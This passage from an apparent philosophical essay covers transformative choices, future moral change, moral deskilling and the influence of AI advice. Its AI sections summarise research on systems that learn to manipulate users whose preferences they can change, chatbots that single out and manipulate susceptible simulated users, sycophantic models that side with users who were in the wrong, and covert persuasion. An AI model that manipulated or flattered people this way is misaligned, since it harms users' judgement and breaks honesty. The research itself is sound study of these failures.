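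Ullmann-Margalit called making such a choice "opting". In *Opting*, an essay she was working on in Berlin in 1984–85, she had already contrasted it with conversion and with drifting. A person who drifts takes one small step after another and never faces the big decision, like the manager who accepted five small headsets in turn.

The philosopher L. A. Paul added a problem about knowledge in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learnt otherwise, such as what a durian tastes like. It is personally transformative if it changes her core values or beliefs. Falling in love can do both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*. Paul uses these ideas in an argument about choosing to become a parent.

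1. To choose rationally in the standard way, a person must know how much she would value each outcome.
2. How much she would value being a parent depends partly on what it would be like for her.
3. She cannot know what it would be like until she has a child.
4. Having the child may also change what she values, so she would judge the experience by a standard she does not yet have.

In Paul's best-known illustration, a person's friends have all become vampires and warmly recommend it. Their testimony is of little use because they judge the change by preferences they acquired as vampires. She suggests that people can still choose rationally if they ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

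This works better for parenthood than for the headset. The manager may not know what wearing it is like, but she can learn from a trial how many patients would fare worse, which is most of what she needs to know. Wanting to discover what it is like to care less about patients would be a poor reason to harm them. Paul's problem about knowledge is therefore smaller in moral cases, but Ullmann-Margalit's problem about standards remains.

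Another defect of the later self's approval is that the choice itself can produce it. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) mentions that many parents come to prefer having had their actual child. If a couple had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child and would presumably have preferred that one. Their later preference therefore cannot show which month was better.

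The earlier self's preferences may not be much more settled than the later self's. In *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, McCoy and Ullman ask whether people facing transformative decisions have any preferences to consult. If a woman works out what she wants only while deciding, her "present values" depend partly on who talks to her during that time.

### Weighing one self against another

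Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) takes both the earlier and the later self into account. A person's past, present and future selves each assign every option a utility, a number for how much that self values it. Pettigrew multiplies each self's utility by a weight and adds up the results. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* uses emigration as an example, citing research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi which suggests that emigrants' values shift towards those of their new country.

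Suppose a woman is deciding whether to emigrate. She now values staying at 6 and emigrating at 2. If she emigrates, she will come to value staying at 3 and emigrating at 9. Let *p* be the weight given to her present values and 1 − *p* the weight given to her changed values.

| Option | Present self | Changed self | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | 6 | 3 | 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 3*p* |
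| Changing | 2 | 9 | 2*p* + 9(1 − *p*) = 9 − 7*p* |

Changing scores higher than staying if 9 − 7*p* is greater than 3 + 3*p*, which is true when *p* is below 0.6. With equal weights, changing scores 5.5 and staying scores 4.5. If her present self has a weight of 0.7, staying scores 5.1 and changing scores 4.1.

Pettigrew does not think rationality requires one set of weights. A person may reasonably give less weight to a self with whom she would have little in common, and he thinks past selves can deserve some weight because of what they gave up. Suppose that at twenty this woman turned down a job abroad to build a life at home, and that her past self gives staying 8 and changing 0. If the past self has a weight of 0.2 and the other two have 0.4 each, staying scores 5.2 and changing 4.4. The method makes her reasons explicit, but much of the original disagreement becomes a disagreement about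 weights.

It also has to deal with a self who may never exist. If the woman stays at home, nobody will ever hold the opinion that staying deserves only a 3. One could count, for each option, only the selves who would exist if she chose it. Staying would then score 6, since she would go on valuing it as she does now, and changing would still score 9 − 7*p*. Changing would then win only if *p* were below about 0.43. Equal weights would now favour staying instead, by 6 to 5.5. Counting only real selves seems natural, but it means that a different set of selves judges each option.

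The sums also assume that a point means the same to both selves. The changed self may just be more emphatic, so that three of her points mean what one point means to her present self. Her scores would then be 1 and 3 on the present scale, and *p* would have to be below a third for changing to win. The two selves might match their scales by finding something they value equally, such as avoiding a broken arm. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney makes a similar proposal for rival moral theories, which is to look for groups that share enough principles to allow comparison. Matching the scales becomes harder the more thoroughly a technology changes its user, because the two selves then value fewer things equally.

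Very high scores also cause a problem, because a manufacturer could tip the result towards changing by making its customers ecstatic. If a device so delighted its user that the changed self gave changing a score of 30, changing would come out ahead on either way of counting unless the present self had more than about 87 per cent of the weight.

Pettigrew's most serious omission, for moral choices, is that his method gives other people no weight of their own. The method seems fair for the emigrant because the gains and losses from her decision are mostly hers. But the manager's headset harms her patients, who are not among her selves. However she divides the weight between the self who cares more and the self who cares less, the patients count only as much as those selves care about them.

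### Whether to follow the morals of the future

In a society, the earlier and later judges are largely different people, and the later ones cannot object while the earlier ones are deciding. *The normative significance of future moral revolutions* examines how people today should respond to the likelihood that morals will change again. Some responses concern what to believe, such as becoming less confident, and others what to do. A key finding, according to a 2022 post on Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, is that the response depends on how certain people are about the future.

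People can be certain that morals will change without knowing in which direction. That gives them no reason to doubt one rule more than another, but it is some reason to keep rules open to amendment. In Vilaça and Karasinski (2023), *Interview with John Danaher on axiological futurism*, Danaher contrasts Ireland, where a simple majority of voters can change the constitution, with the United States, whose latest amendment, a minor one about congressional pay, was first proposed over 200 years before it was adopted. But changes to an easily amended constitution can also make it worse, so a society that expects its concern for others to weaken might want to make some protections hard to remove.

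If people know how moral views will change, they may be tempted to adopt the later views early. Danaher notes that American judges in some constitutional cases have wanted to be on the "right side of history". Their reasoning works only if later people will judge better. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that someone who is sure what she will believe tomorrow should believe it today. David Christensen replied with the case of a drug that makes people believe they can fly. Someone about to take it should not start believing she can fly, because the drug would produce that belief whether or not it was true.

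The same test applies to predicted morals. A forecast of moral opinion is evidence about what is wrong only when it comes with some account of why opinion will change. Suppose someone thinks a practice is equally likely to be wrong or not wrong. If later generations would be 90 per cent likely to condemn it if it were wrong and 30 per cent likely if it were not, learning that they will condemn it should raise the probability that it is wrong from 50 to 75 per cent. If an advertising campaign would make them condemn it in either case, learning that they will condemn it should not change the probability.

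In *Axiological Futurism* (2021), Danaher proposes studying such changes systematically. He complains that forecasters usually imagine great technological change while keeping values fixed. The European Union, for example, treats dignity, freedom and equality as settled and asks whether each new technology respects them. Danaher wants researchers to map the "axiological possibility space", the range of value systems people might come to hold, and to work out what could move a society from one to another. They might start by listing the ways a single value can vary. For example, a society can rank high or low on equality of opportunity and high or low on equality of outcome, which gives four combinations.

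He answers the objection that people are trapped inside their own morality by pointing out that historians can describe what it was like to believe that the sun goes round the earth without believing it themselves. This is a good reply about describing other moralities, but it helps less with evaluating them, since a historian can understand a slaveholder's outlook perfectly and still have to decide what to think of it.

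The space of possible future values is also enormous, and includes a world in which the only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, would consider only "realistic" possibilities, for which researchers have some positive support, such as a plausible mechanism or a historical precedent. To guide decisions, he would concentrate on possibilities that could do serious harm, as climate scientists do when they cannot tell which outcome is most likely. He also doubts Danaher's suggestion that the list of possible goods is more or less complete. Sustainability is a recent addition, and being born out of wedlock, once a grave matter in England, has arguably lost all moral significance there.

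Danaher draws on the historian Ian Morris, who thinks a society's values depend largely on how it obtains energy. Foragers cannot control their food supply, so they share it and value equality. Farmers need heavy labour and orderly inheritance, and came to justify slavery, rank and the control of women's sexuality. Societies that burn fossil fuels became more equal again in politics and between the sexes, though less so in wealth, and much less tolerant of violence. Danaher adapts the idea by asking whether a society relies most on the intelligence of individuals, groups or machines, and expects it to develop values that protect the kind it relies on. In the interview he says he isn't convinced this model is correct.

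On Morris's theory, farmers approved of hierarchy because it suited farming, and future people may likewise approve of whatever suits their technology. If he is even roughly right, their approval would be weak evidence that they were right, though it would not show that they were wrong. This is a problem for anyone who wants to defer to future moral judgments, and it applies equally to the belief in equality among people who now burn fossil fuels.

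Anticipating future morals also tends to turn into shaping them. Rini (2015) warns that the people who benefit from existing power would probably control any technology for shaping morals, and might produce generations less willing to question oppressive norms. She adds that later people might resent finding that an earlier generation had biased their moral judgment. They could hardly object to every influence, since all parents influence their children, but they would have a stronger complaint if the influence had been designed to stop them from complaining.

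### Revolutions and progress

Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, studied technomoral revolutions, their term for large moral changes in which technology played a noteworthy part. They started with the change in a society and then looked for the technology involved, whereas earlier writers had usually started with a device.

Their first case is the end of duelling in Britain by the mid-nineteenth century. Kwame Anthony Appiah had argued that duels stopped being a way for gentlemen to defend their honour partly because businessmen and tradesmen took them up. Hopster and colleagues propose that pistols helped to end duelling by making it more common, since a tradesman could learn to fire a pistol without the years of practice a sword required. People had long made moral arguments against duelling, but the practice continued until it no longer served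 its social purpose.

That did not require better moral judgement. Technology can also stabilise a moral system. Hopster and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the revolutions they discuss were improvements. That question matters because a revolution can be as deep as the abolition of slavery but be a change for the worse. The plough is their oldest case, and economists have connected plough farming with lasting inequality between men and women.

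Judging whether a change was for better or worse requires a criterion of moral progress. In *The Nature of Moral Progress* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2022), Danaher lists the usual examples, including the abolition of slavery, rights for women and racial minorities, and the decriminalisation of homosexuality, and asks what they have in common. They all extend concern or respect to people who had been denied it. By this criterion, the headset would count as regress because it reduces the manager's concern for strangers. But wider concern is an improvement only if those newly included can benefit from it. If hospitals reserved beds for robots that felt nothing, patients would lose those beds without anyone benefiting.

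Philip Kitcher offers another criterion. He thinks morality arose to solve problems of living together, above all people's failure to respond to one another's needs, and progresses when it solves them better. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell add that people can also make moral progress when they stop treating something harmless as wrong, as when the English stopped despising children born outside marriage. Sauer (2023), in *Moral Teleology*, counts technology among the mechanisms that can produce moral progress.

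These criteria agree about slavery but not about harder cases. A traditional Dutch Catholic could accept Kitcher's criterion and still say that the pill weakened families, while Buchanan and Powell could see the decline of chastity as the end of a needless restriction. Still, the criteria let people argue about needs, exclusion and harm instead of only about which standpoint came first. People can also apply them while a change is under way, provided that someone asks those whose needs are at stake.

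### Four rules

Anyone who has to decide before the evidence is complete needs a rule about whose judgement to use. The simplest is to judge by present values, because they are the only ones available at the time. In the 1830s several American slave states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, or tightened existing bans. Legislators feared that reading would encourage resistance to slavery, which they considered harmful, so under this rule they should have gone ahead with the ban. Enslaved people had present values too and would have answered differently, so the rule is at its worst when it lets one group decide for everyone.

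Danaher and Petersen (*In Defence of the Hivemind Society*) argue, more speculatively, that people who used technology to join their minds and give up individuality might flourish, although the idea now horrifies most readers. That horror may be a prejudice or an accurate sense of what they would lose. Present values are a poor basis for deciding which, because the horror is part of them.

Judging by later values has a worse counterexample. Suppose a firm sells an implant that removes the desire for companionship. Its users let their friendships lapse without feeling lonely, and a year later all of them say they would have it again. By the later standard the implant is a complete success, yet the users have lost their friends and only their ability to mind has been removed. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters could deny that this is a loss to the users, but she would still have to count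 the loss to the friends they dropped. The case repeats the circularity problem of moral enhancement. The later standard also doesn't specify how much later to judge. A thousand years after the plough was introduced, farmers approved of the society it had helped to make, but many of their descendants do not.

Requiring approval from both standpoints avoids endorsing the implant, since lonely people who value friendship might well refuse it beforehand. But the rule also lets people block a change from the less enlightened standpoint. A slaveholder who later came to see slavery as a crime would have rejected abolition beforehand, so abolition would fail the test. The rule can also be too lenient when the two standpoints share a fault. A faster way of catching runaways would have pleased many slaveholders both before and after they used it.

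The remaining rule is to consider how the change came about. A later judgement deserves more trust if the person was informed, was free to refuse, could hear criticism, and could go back. This distinguishes the manager who changes her mind because a trial found less harm than she had thought from the one who changes hers because a device has dulled her concern. The rule also avoids the charge of relativism, since it does not treat every settled opinion as equally good.

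None of its four conditions is strictly necessary. People cannot be fully informed about parenthood before they become parents, and people who have learnt to read cannot unlearn it. In 1957 American soldiers escorted nine black pupils into a school in Little Rock after white crowds and the state's governor had tried to keep them out. White people who later came to accept mixed schools did so partly under compulsion, but few would now say this discredits their change of mind.

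The conditions are also not quite sufficient. A man might read every study of the implant, buy it freely, listen patiently to its critics, and own a switch that turns it off, yet never use the switch because he has stopped wanting what turning the implant off would restore. He would need a break like the ones suggested for the small headsets, long enough to want friends again before he decided. If he still chose the implant then, the objection to his choice would be much weaker.

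The conditions are best treated as evidence of whether a judge is reliable. They don't settle whether a change is good or bad, so there is reason to look for further support whether or not a change meets them. The other rules each choose a standpoint by its place in time, which is much weaker evidence of whether the person holding it has noticed what matters.

### The same problem in training AI

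Engineers face a version of this problem when they train an AI system to satisfy people whose preferences it can change. They commonly score the system's actions with a reward function, a rule based on what a person wants, and assume that this function stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their model, each action can change the situation and the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same action may score well in one state and badly in another.

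In one example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing, which scores 0. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown them −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it +100. The system shows them to him three times.

| Whose scores count | Sum | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 | +100 |
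| Bob as he is at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 | +300 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time resemble the middle row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers resembles the last row, and can reward flattery or hiding information. They also prove a result for simple cases with two cognitive states and no way back. If influencing the person would raise the long-run average score, a system that maximises moment-by-moment scores over a long enough period will influence them.

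Looking less far ahead does not reliably help. A system that optimizes only for the next click may choose misleading headlines, which please users now and disappoint them later. The approach in the first row can also fail. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when engineers record his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will draw him back if he starts to change his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system based on his original ambition would make him a poet and keep encouraging him while he was miserable.

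Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives in all.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Gives manipulation still freer rein |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that |
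| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One standpoint chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every standpoint the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

The last objective is their own, and resembles the rule requiring approval from both standpoints. A system may act only if, from every reachable standpoint, the result is at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, it must choose one that cannot be made better from one standpoint without becoming worse from another. The woman who rates staying 6 and changing 2 would stay at home, however happy she might have been abroad.

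Under this objective, "reachable" includes states that only the system could bring about, so, oddly, a system's power to corrupt someone can prevent it from helping him. Suppose Bob wants a course on checking sources but would hate it if he became a conspiracy theorist. If the system could turn him into one, it is not allowed to offer the course, because that possible Bob would object. A less powerful system that could not corrupt him would be allowed to offer it.

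Carroll and colleagues found that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their small, invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Real systems would have to learn how people's preferences change, but they assumed that the system already knows this exactly, so the difficulty does not come merely from ignorance.

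Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make influence look welcome. If the conspiracy theories are replaced with physiotherapy, which Bob hates at first and is later glad of, most people would want the system to persist. The scores are identical, so the difference must lie in what happened to Bob and why he now approves. Their model has no direct way for a person to evaluate a change from one reward function to another, and they suggest adding one. Without it, none of the eight objectives can fully express the rule that a change should be judged by how it came about.

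In late 2024 Marcus Williams, Carroll and other researchers tested a related danger by training chatbots on feedback from simulated users. The chatbots learned to manipulate users who rewarded manipulation. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally, which would make the behaviour hard to detect from averages across all users. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that such training can encourage manipulation, but not how much it would change real people's values.

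## Loss of moral skill through disuse, and the influence of AI advice, 2015 to 2026

An AI system can also affect people's moral judgement even if no one trained it to please or manipulate them. If people leave a certain kind of decision to a machine for long enough, they may get worse at making it. The American philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling. She borrowed "deskilling" from sociologists, who had used it to describe what happened to machinists when factories bought automatic tools.

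Suppose the company sells the hospital manager a program in place of the headset. The program chooses which patients the wards will turn away, and she approves its list each morning. After five years she cares about patients as much as ever, so her weight on harm is still 3. But she can no longer tell from a file who would suffer most. When the company offers her a new policy with a benefit of 10, she estimates its harm at 2, although it is 4. She works out 10 − (3 × 2) = +4 and accepts. With her old skill she would have worked out 10 − (3 × 4) = −2 and refused.

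### Virtue, skill and practice

Vallor first made the argument about armed forces in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), then extended it to other technologies in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). The argument has five steps.

1. A virtue, such as honesty or compassion, is a lasting state of character that reliably leads a person to act well.
2. Wanting to act well is not enough. A person also needs moral skill, the ability to see what a situation calls for and to do it.
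3. People acquire moral skill by repeated practice, at first with somebody to copy, and with feedback on their mistakes.
4. Some technologies take over the activities that give people this practice, or crowd them out.
5. Unless people get the practice elsewhere, they will lose the skill or never acquire it, and the virtue will go with it.

An honest person has to know whom to tell a painful truth, when to tell it and how much to say, and she cannot learn this from a textbook. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who compared acquiring a virtue to learning a craft. However, Humanising Machine Intelligence's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, the plan of a research project at the Australian National University, allows that people might acquire skill in moral judgement by thinking alone. Step 4 is an empirical claim, and Vallor accepts that whether it holds depends on how people use a particular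 technology. Computers, for example, freed many office workers from filing and copying and gave them harder work to do.

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Adam Poulsen doubts step 5, arguing that people will keep needing moral reasoning as long as they deal with anyone at all. This is a good reason not to expect a general collapse, but narrower losses are still possible. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people may always hand over the same task first, and so lose one skill while keeping the rest. The manager, for example, may forget how to read a patient's file but remain as tactful as ever with her family and colleagues.

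### Weapons, screens and care robots

Vallor's most developed example is the automated weapon. Its supervisor may have to watch dozens or hundreds of drones at once, with a fraction of a second to veto an attack. That leaves no time to investigate or reflect, so the supervisor gets little practice in deciding when force is justified. People normally learn to judge a kind of decision by making many like it themselves, so Vallor asks how such a supervisor could ever become fit to overrule the machine. She also doubts that soldiers could learn courage in a classroom or a simulator, where their mistakes have no lasting consequences.

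New media put the skill of attention at risk. A man who keeps glancing at his phone while a friend describes her divorce may miss that she is close to tears, and if he does this every evening he gets little practice in noticing such things. Vallor cited a 2009 study by Eyal Ophir, Clifford Nass and Anthony Wagner, in which people who often used several media at once were more easily distracted by irrelevant information. But people who are easily distracted may be more inclined to use several media at once. The study also tested attention to shapes and letters, which is quite different from attention to a friend.

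Robots that look after old or sick people might deprive human carers of practice in caring. Philosophers had mostly asked how such robots would affect patients. In the 2011 article *Carebots and Caregivers*, Vallor asked how they would affect the carers, who may become better people through the work. Caring for a helpless parent can teach a daughter patience, but it can also exhaust her until she has none left, and a robot that lifted her father out of bed might then help.

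Vallor thought the same technologies could build moral skill, but she saw little commercial pressure to use them that way. An army could use AI to point out morally important features of a battlefield, or to tell soldiers afterwards how well their decisions had matched their own standards of restraint. The manager's program could ask her to choose first, then show her which file she had misread.

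Some practice may also harm people. *A Taste of Armageddon* considers whether autonomous weapons could protect soldiers from moral injury, which it treats as a deterioration of character that killing can cause. If killing has this effect, automating it would spare soldiers some harmful practice.

### Whether people or institutions lose the skill

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects that Vallor's argument depends on military virtue being a separate kind of virtue that people can acquire only in war. If courage in battle is a form of ordinary courage, a decent person who has never fought already has much of what she needs to supervise a weapon. Hovd thinks this view is more plausible, because most soldiers see too little combat to have learnt their morals from it. He adds that if people could learn to judge war only through war, elected politicians would be unfit to control an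 army.

Hovd uses one of Vallor's own examples against her. In March 1968 American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people around the Vietnamese village of My Lai. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and some fleeing villagers to stop the killing. Vallor admires him as a model of military virtue. Hovd agrees, but notes that Thompson had been a boy scout and an active churchgoer, and that his family in Georgia had denounced racism, so Thompson could have learnt what he needed at home.

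Hovd also retells a story by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. In Afghanistan in 2004, a girl of five or six came towards Scharre's sniper team with some goats, acting as a lookout for the Taliban. She was a lawful target under the laws of war, but nobody on the team suggested shooting her. Presumably they had learned that it would be wrong before they ever went to war.

These stories show that people bring a good deal of moral skill to a job from outside it. But both involve wrongs that almost anyone could recognise. Deciding how many civilian deaths a military target is worth is harder, and a kind upbringing may not be enough. Hovd grants that people must learn to apply their character in a new setting, and Vallor could reply that automation removes this learning.

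Hovd thinks an army is more likely to lose moral skill because the institution changes while its people stay the same. He compares these people to a champion skier from the 1970s, who would struggle in a modern race because skis have changed. Drones made air strikes cheap and put no pilot at risk, so the United States could carry out many more of them. A government lawyer defended the strikes by arguing that drones are not unlawful in themselves and that American forces had targeted enemy leaders since the Second World War. Hovd replies that this defense ignores scale, because whole communities now had to live beneath aircraft that might attack at any time. Officials who judged each strike by standards suited to rare strikes could overlook this effect without having become less perceptive.

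This resembles Anders's view that people had become able to do more than they could imagine. The officials would presumably judge a case that didn't involve drones as well as ever, so their capacities have not changed in the sense relevant to premise 2. Hovd and Vallor use one name for two different problems. More practice would help Vallor's supervisor, whereas Hovd's officials need somebody to add up the strikes and ask the people living under them.

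Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, sides with Vallor and expects autonomous weapons to make soldiers slack and military ethics to fade for lack of repetition. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that the martial virtues still matter, and cite the moral conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine. The pilots' conduct is good evidence that distance from the battlefield need not destroy moral skill, but it is weaker evidence about soldiers who let a machine choose the target, because pilots who pick their own targets get plenty of practice.

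### Hostile environments and bad habits

Hovd assumes that ordinary life will keep teaching people morals. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, is less sure. She worries about people losing a few core capacities, including knowing, creating, caring for others and exerting one's will. She does not mind if they forget how to weave baskets, since new tools have always made some skills useless and freed time for others. She calls an environment "capacity-hostile" if it gives people few occasions to use the core capacities and discourages them from looking for more. She thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to resist such an environment by willpower.

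Ferdman's main example is a personal assistant built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It might plan a woman's day, remind her to ring her brother, and draft her message to him after a quarrel. None of this does much harm by itself. But Ferdman thinks that one assistant doing all of it could turn its user from someone who makes plans into someone who follows them. She accepts that there would be no problem if the woman used the saved time to exercise the same capacities in other ways. Researchers could test whether people do this by giving assistants to half of a group of volunteers and recording what everyone did with their evenings.

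Ferdman also explains how such a loss could escape notice. People learn to value a capacity by developing it, usually alongside others who value it too. A woman who has never learnt to comfort a friend well may see little difference between a clumsy message and a good one, and so have no reason to practise. If her friends never learnt either, none of them will point out the difference. The account is plausible, but Ferdman gives little evidence that this is happening to anyone's moral capacities. She mentions declining ethical sensitivity in healthcare, but she relies on other people's reports, and one of the studies she cites alongside them measured how well doctors find growths in the bowel, which is not a moral skill.

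In *The dark side of technomoral life*, Forstenzer, Chubb and Kidd (2026) criticise writers on AI ethics for concentrating on virtue, flourishing and progress and neglecting vice and corruption. They draw their examples from universities. Their criticism adds to Vallor's argument, because a technology can give people bad practice as well as take away good practice. A lecturer who lets a chatbot comment on her students' essays and signs the comments herself may lose the ability to read essays closely, and she is also getting used to pretending that the chatbot's work is hers.

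Robert Sparrow argues in *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots* that mistreating a robot can be a vice, while treating one well is at best morally neutral, because a virtuous person does not forget that it is a robot. If he is right, people can practise vices on machines more easily than virtues. A morally neutral act can still train a useful skill, as when a medical student practises taking blood on a rubber arm.

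### When the machine does better

*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) gives two reasons why losing a skill might matter even if a machine does the job better. The machine may fail, and how much the loss matters then depends on how long the failure lasts and how urgent the work is. The skill may also be valuable for its own sake.

Vallor relies mainly on the second reason. She says that even if machines came to make fewer mistakes than the best soldiers, the loss of human moral skill would still be regrettable, much as it would be sad if nobody could make beautiful things any more. She agrees that casualties must also count. But if soldiers would kill ten civilians by mistake and machines would kill six, it would be hard to justify the four extra deaths by saying that soldiers need to keep in practice.

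The risk of failure is a better reason to maintain moral skill. Humanising Machine Intelligence cites an irony that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. People learn a skill on easy cases, but when machines take those over, people are left with the hard ones machines cannot handle. The project adds that moral norms change, while a system trained on past decisions reproduces past values, so people need enough skill to revise the system.

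Another difficulty with the reply is that somebody has to establish that the machine does better. People can often do this without the skill that the machine replaces. Someone who cannot add can check one calculator against another, and passengers who cannot fly can tell whether the plane has landed safely. But to judge whether a program chooses well which patients to turn away, a person has to compare a postponed hip operation with a frightened old man's night in a corridor, which is the kind of judgement the managers used to practise.

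Suppose a panel of experienced managers reviews 100 of the program's decisions and disagrees with eight. Ten years later a new panel, whose members trained with the program, disagrees with none. The program may have improved, or the new panel may have learnt from it what to think, and nobody could tell which from the scores. So the reply holds only where people can check the results without the lost skill. In most real cases they can do this only in part. People with no special skill would recognize a very bad program from the deaths and complaints, but they might not notice a slightly callous one for years.

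Humanising Machine Intelligence suggests that AI systems should pass a random sample of decisions to people, to keep them in practice. This need not add many mistakes. Suppose the program makes 1,000 decisions a year and gets 2 per cent of them wrong by the standards of today's experienced managers, while the manager working alone would get 10 per cent wrong. If she takes 50 of the decisions, she will make about five mistakes where the program would have made one. The hospital could avoid the extra four by having her decide the 50 cases only as an exercise, before she sees the program's answers. But her choices would then have no consequences, and Vallor thought that people learn little about morality from such choices.

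### Advice and flattery

Deskilling would take months or years, but AI advice can influence a judgement within minutes. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl reported an experiment with an early version of ChatGPT. When they asked it repeatedly whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, it sometimes produced an argument for the sacrifice and sometimes one against. They showed one of these answers to each of 767 Americans, who then judged a dilemma about a runaway trolley. People tended to agree with the answer they had read, even if they knew that a chatbot had written it. Yet 80 per cent said they would have judged the same way without reading it.

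People found later models' advice more impressive. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and her colleagues, Americans rated ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral and trustworthy than advice from Appiah's column in The New York Times. But the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports research by Myers and Everett in which people expected AI advisers to be utilitarian and trusted utilitarian advisers less. Neither result shows whether the advice is good, because people also like advice that flatters them.

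*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 11 AI models flattered their users. The study used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum readers had voted that all of these writers had, but on average the models answered that the writer was not at fault 51 per cent of the time. Developers have since replaced many of those models, so the figure may no longer hold.

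The team then ran two experiments. In one, people imagined themselves in a quarrel of this kind and read an AI answer that either took their side or agreed with the voters. In the other, people discussed a real quarrel of their own over eight exchanges with a chatbot set up either to flatter them or not. Everyone then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

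| Quarrel | People | Belief in being right, with flattery | Willingness to repair, with flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined | 804 | 62 per cent higher | 28 per cent lower |
| Their own | 800 | 25 per cent higher | 10 per cent lower |

The 10 per cent difference is about half a point on a seven-point scale. Both experiments compared a flattering AI with an unflattering one, and the table gives no figures for people who had talked to nobody. The unflattering AI may therefore account for some of the difference by making people more willing to apologise than they would have been alone. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended to do, and some participants who did not intend to apologise may have done so anyway.

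The flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or that person's point of view. It may therefore have changed what participants were thinking about but not their ability to see another side. The team could have tested this by asking participants a month later to judge a new quarrel without AI.

People rated the flattering answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and were more willing to use that AI again. This is a small-scale example of the circularity problem of moral enhancement, because people approved of an adviser that made their judgement worse. It also supports Carroll's warning that training chatbots on users' ratings can reward flattery.

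### Leaving the dishonesty to a machine

In 2025 Nils Köbis and his colleagues published experiments in which people rolled dice and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. When people reported the numbers themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. When they could leave the reporting to a machine and tell it how far to favour profit over accuracy, only about 12 to 16 per cent were honest. Among people who had to write explicit rules for the machine, about three-quarters were honest.

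Someone who sets a dial to "profit" never has to state a false number, so cheating feels less like lying. The people who cheated this way may still have been as able as everyone else to recognise dishonesty. Humanising Machine Intelligence had proposed an experiment to test whether delegation has effects beyond the delegated task. Volunteers would make moral decisions themselves, make them with some automation, or leave them entirely to a machine, and would then get a chance to cheat on a separate task. If those who had left everything to the machine cheated more, delegation would have had such an effect, though it might be an effect on motivation rather than skill.

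AI that keeps people honest could also undermine cooperation. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a population in which some people are selfish and others are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they can trust the other person. When an AI prevents its user from cheating, conditional cooperators can trust her and cooperate, while selfish people take advantage of her. To use invented payoffs, a conditional cooperator might get 3 from meeting her and a selfish person 5. In the model, the outlook with the higher payoff spreads, so conditional cooperators become rarer until nobody adopts the AI. Cooperation can survive if people are able to refuse to deal with one another. The model describes a change in how common each outlook is, which doesn't require anyone to lose a moral skill. Real people also take their outlook from parents, friends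 and religion.

### Changed opinions and changed abilities

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and other experts in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems persuaded people more reliably than the experts did, and were nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Their advantage came largely from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

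A person who gives money after hearing more about hungry children has changed her conduct and perhaps her opinion, but she probably applied the same sympathy and reasoning as before to the new information.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's views without their noticing. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot platform and left the chatbot unaltered for the first four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which it argued openly.

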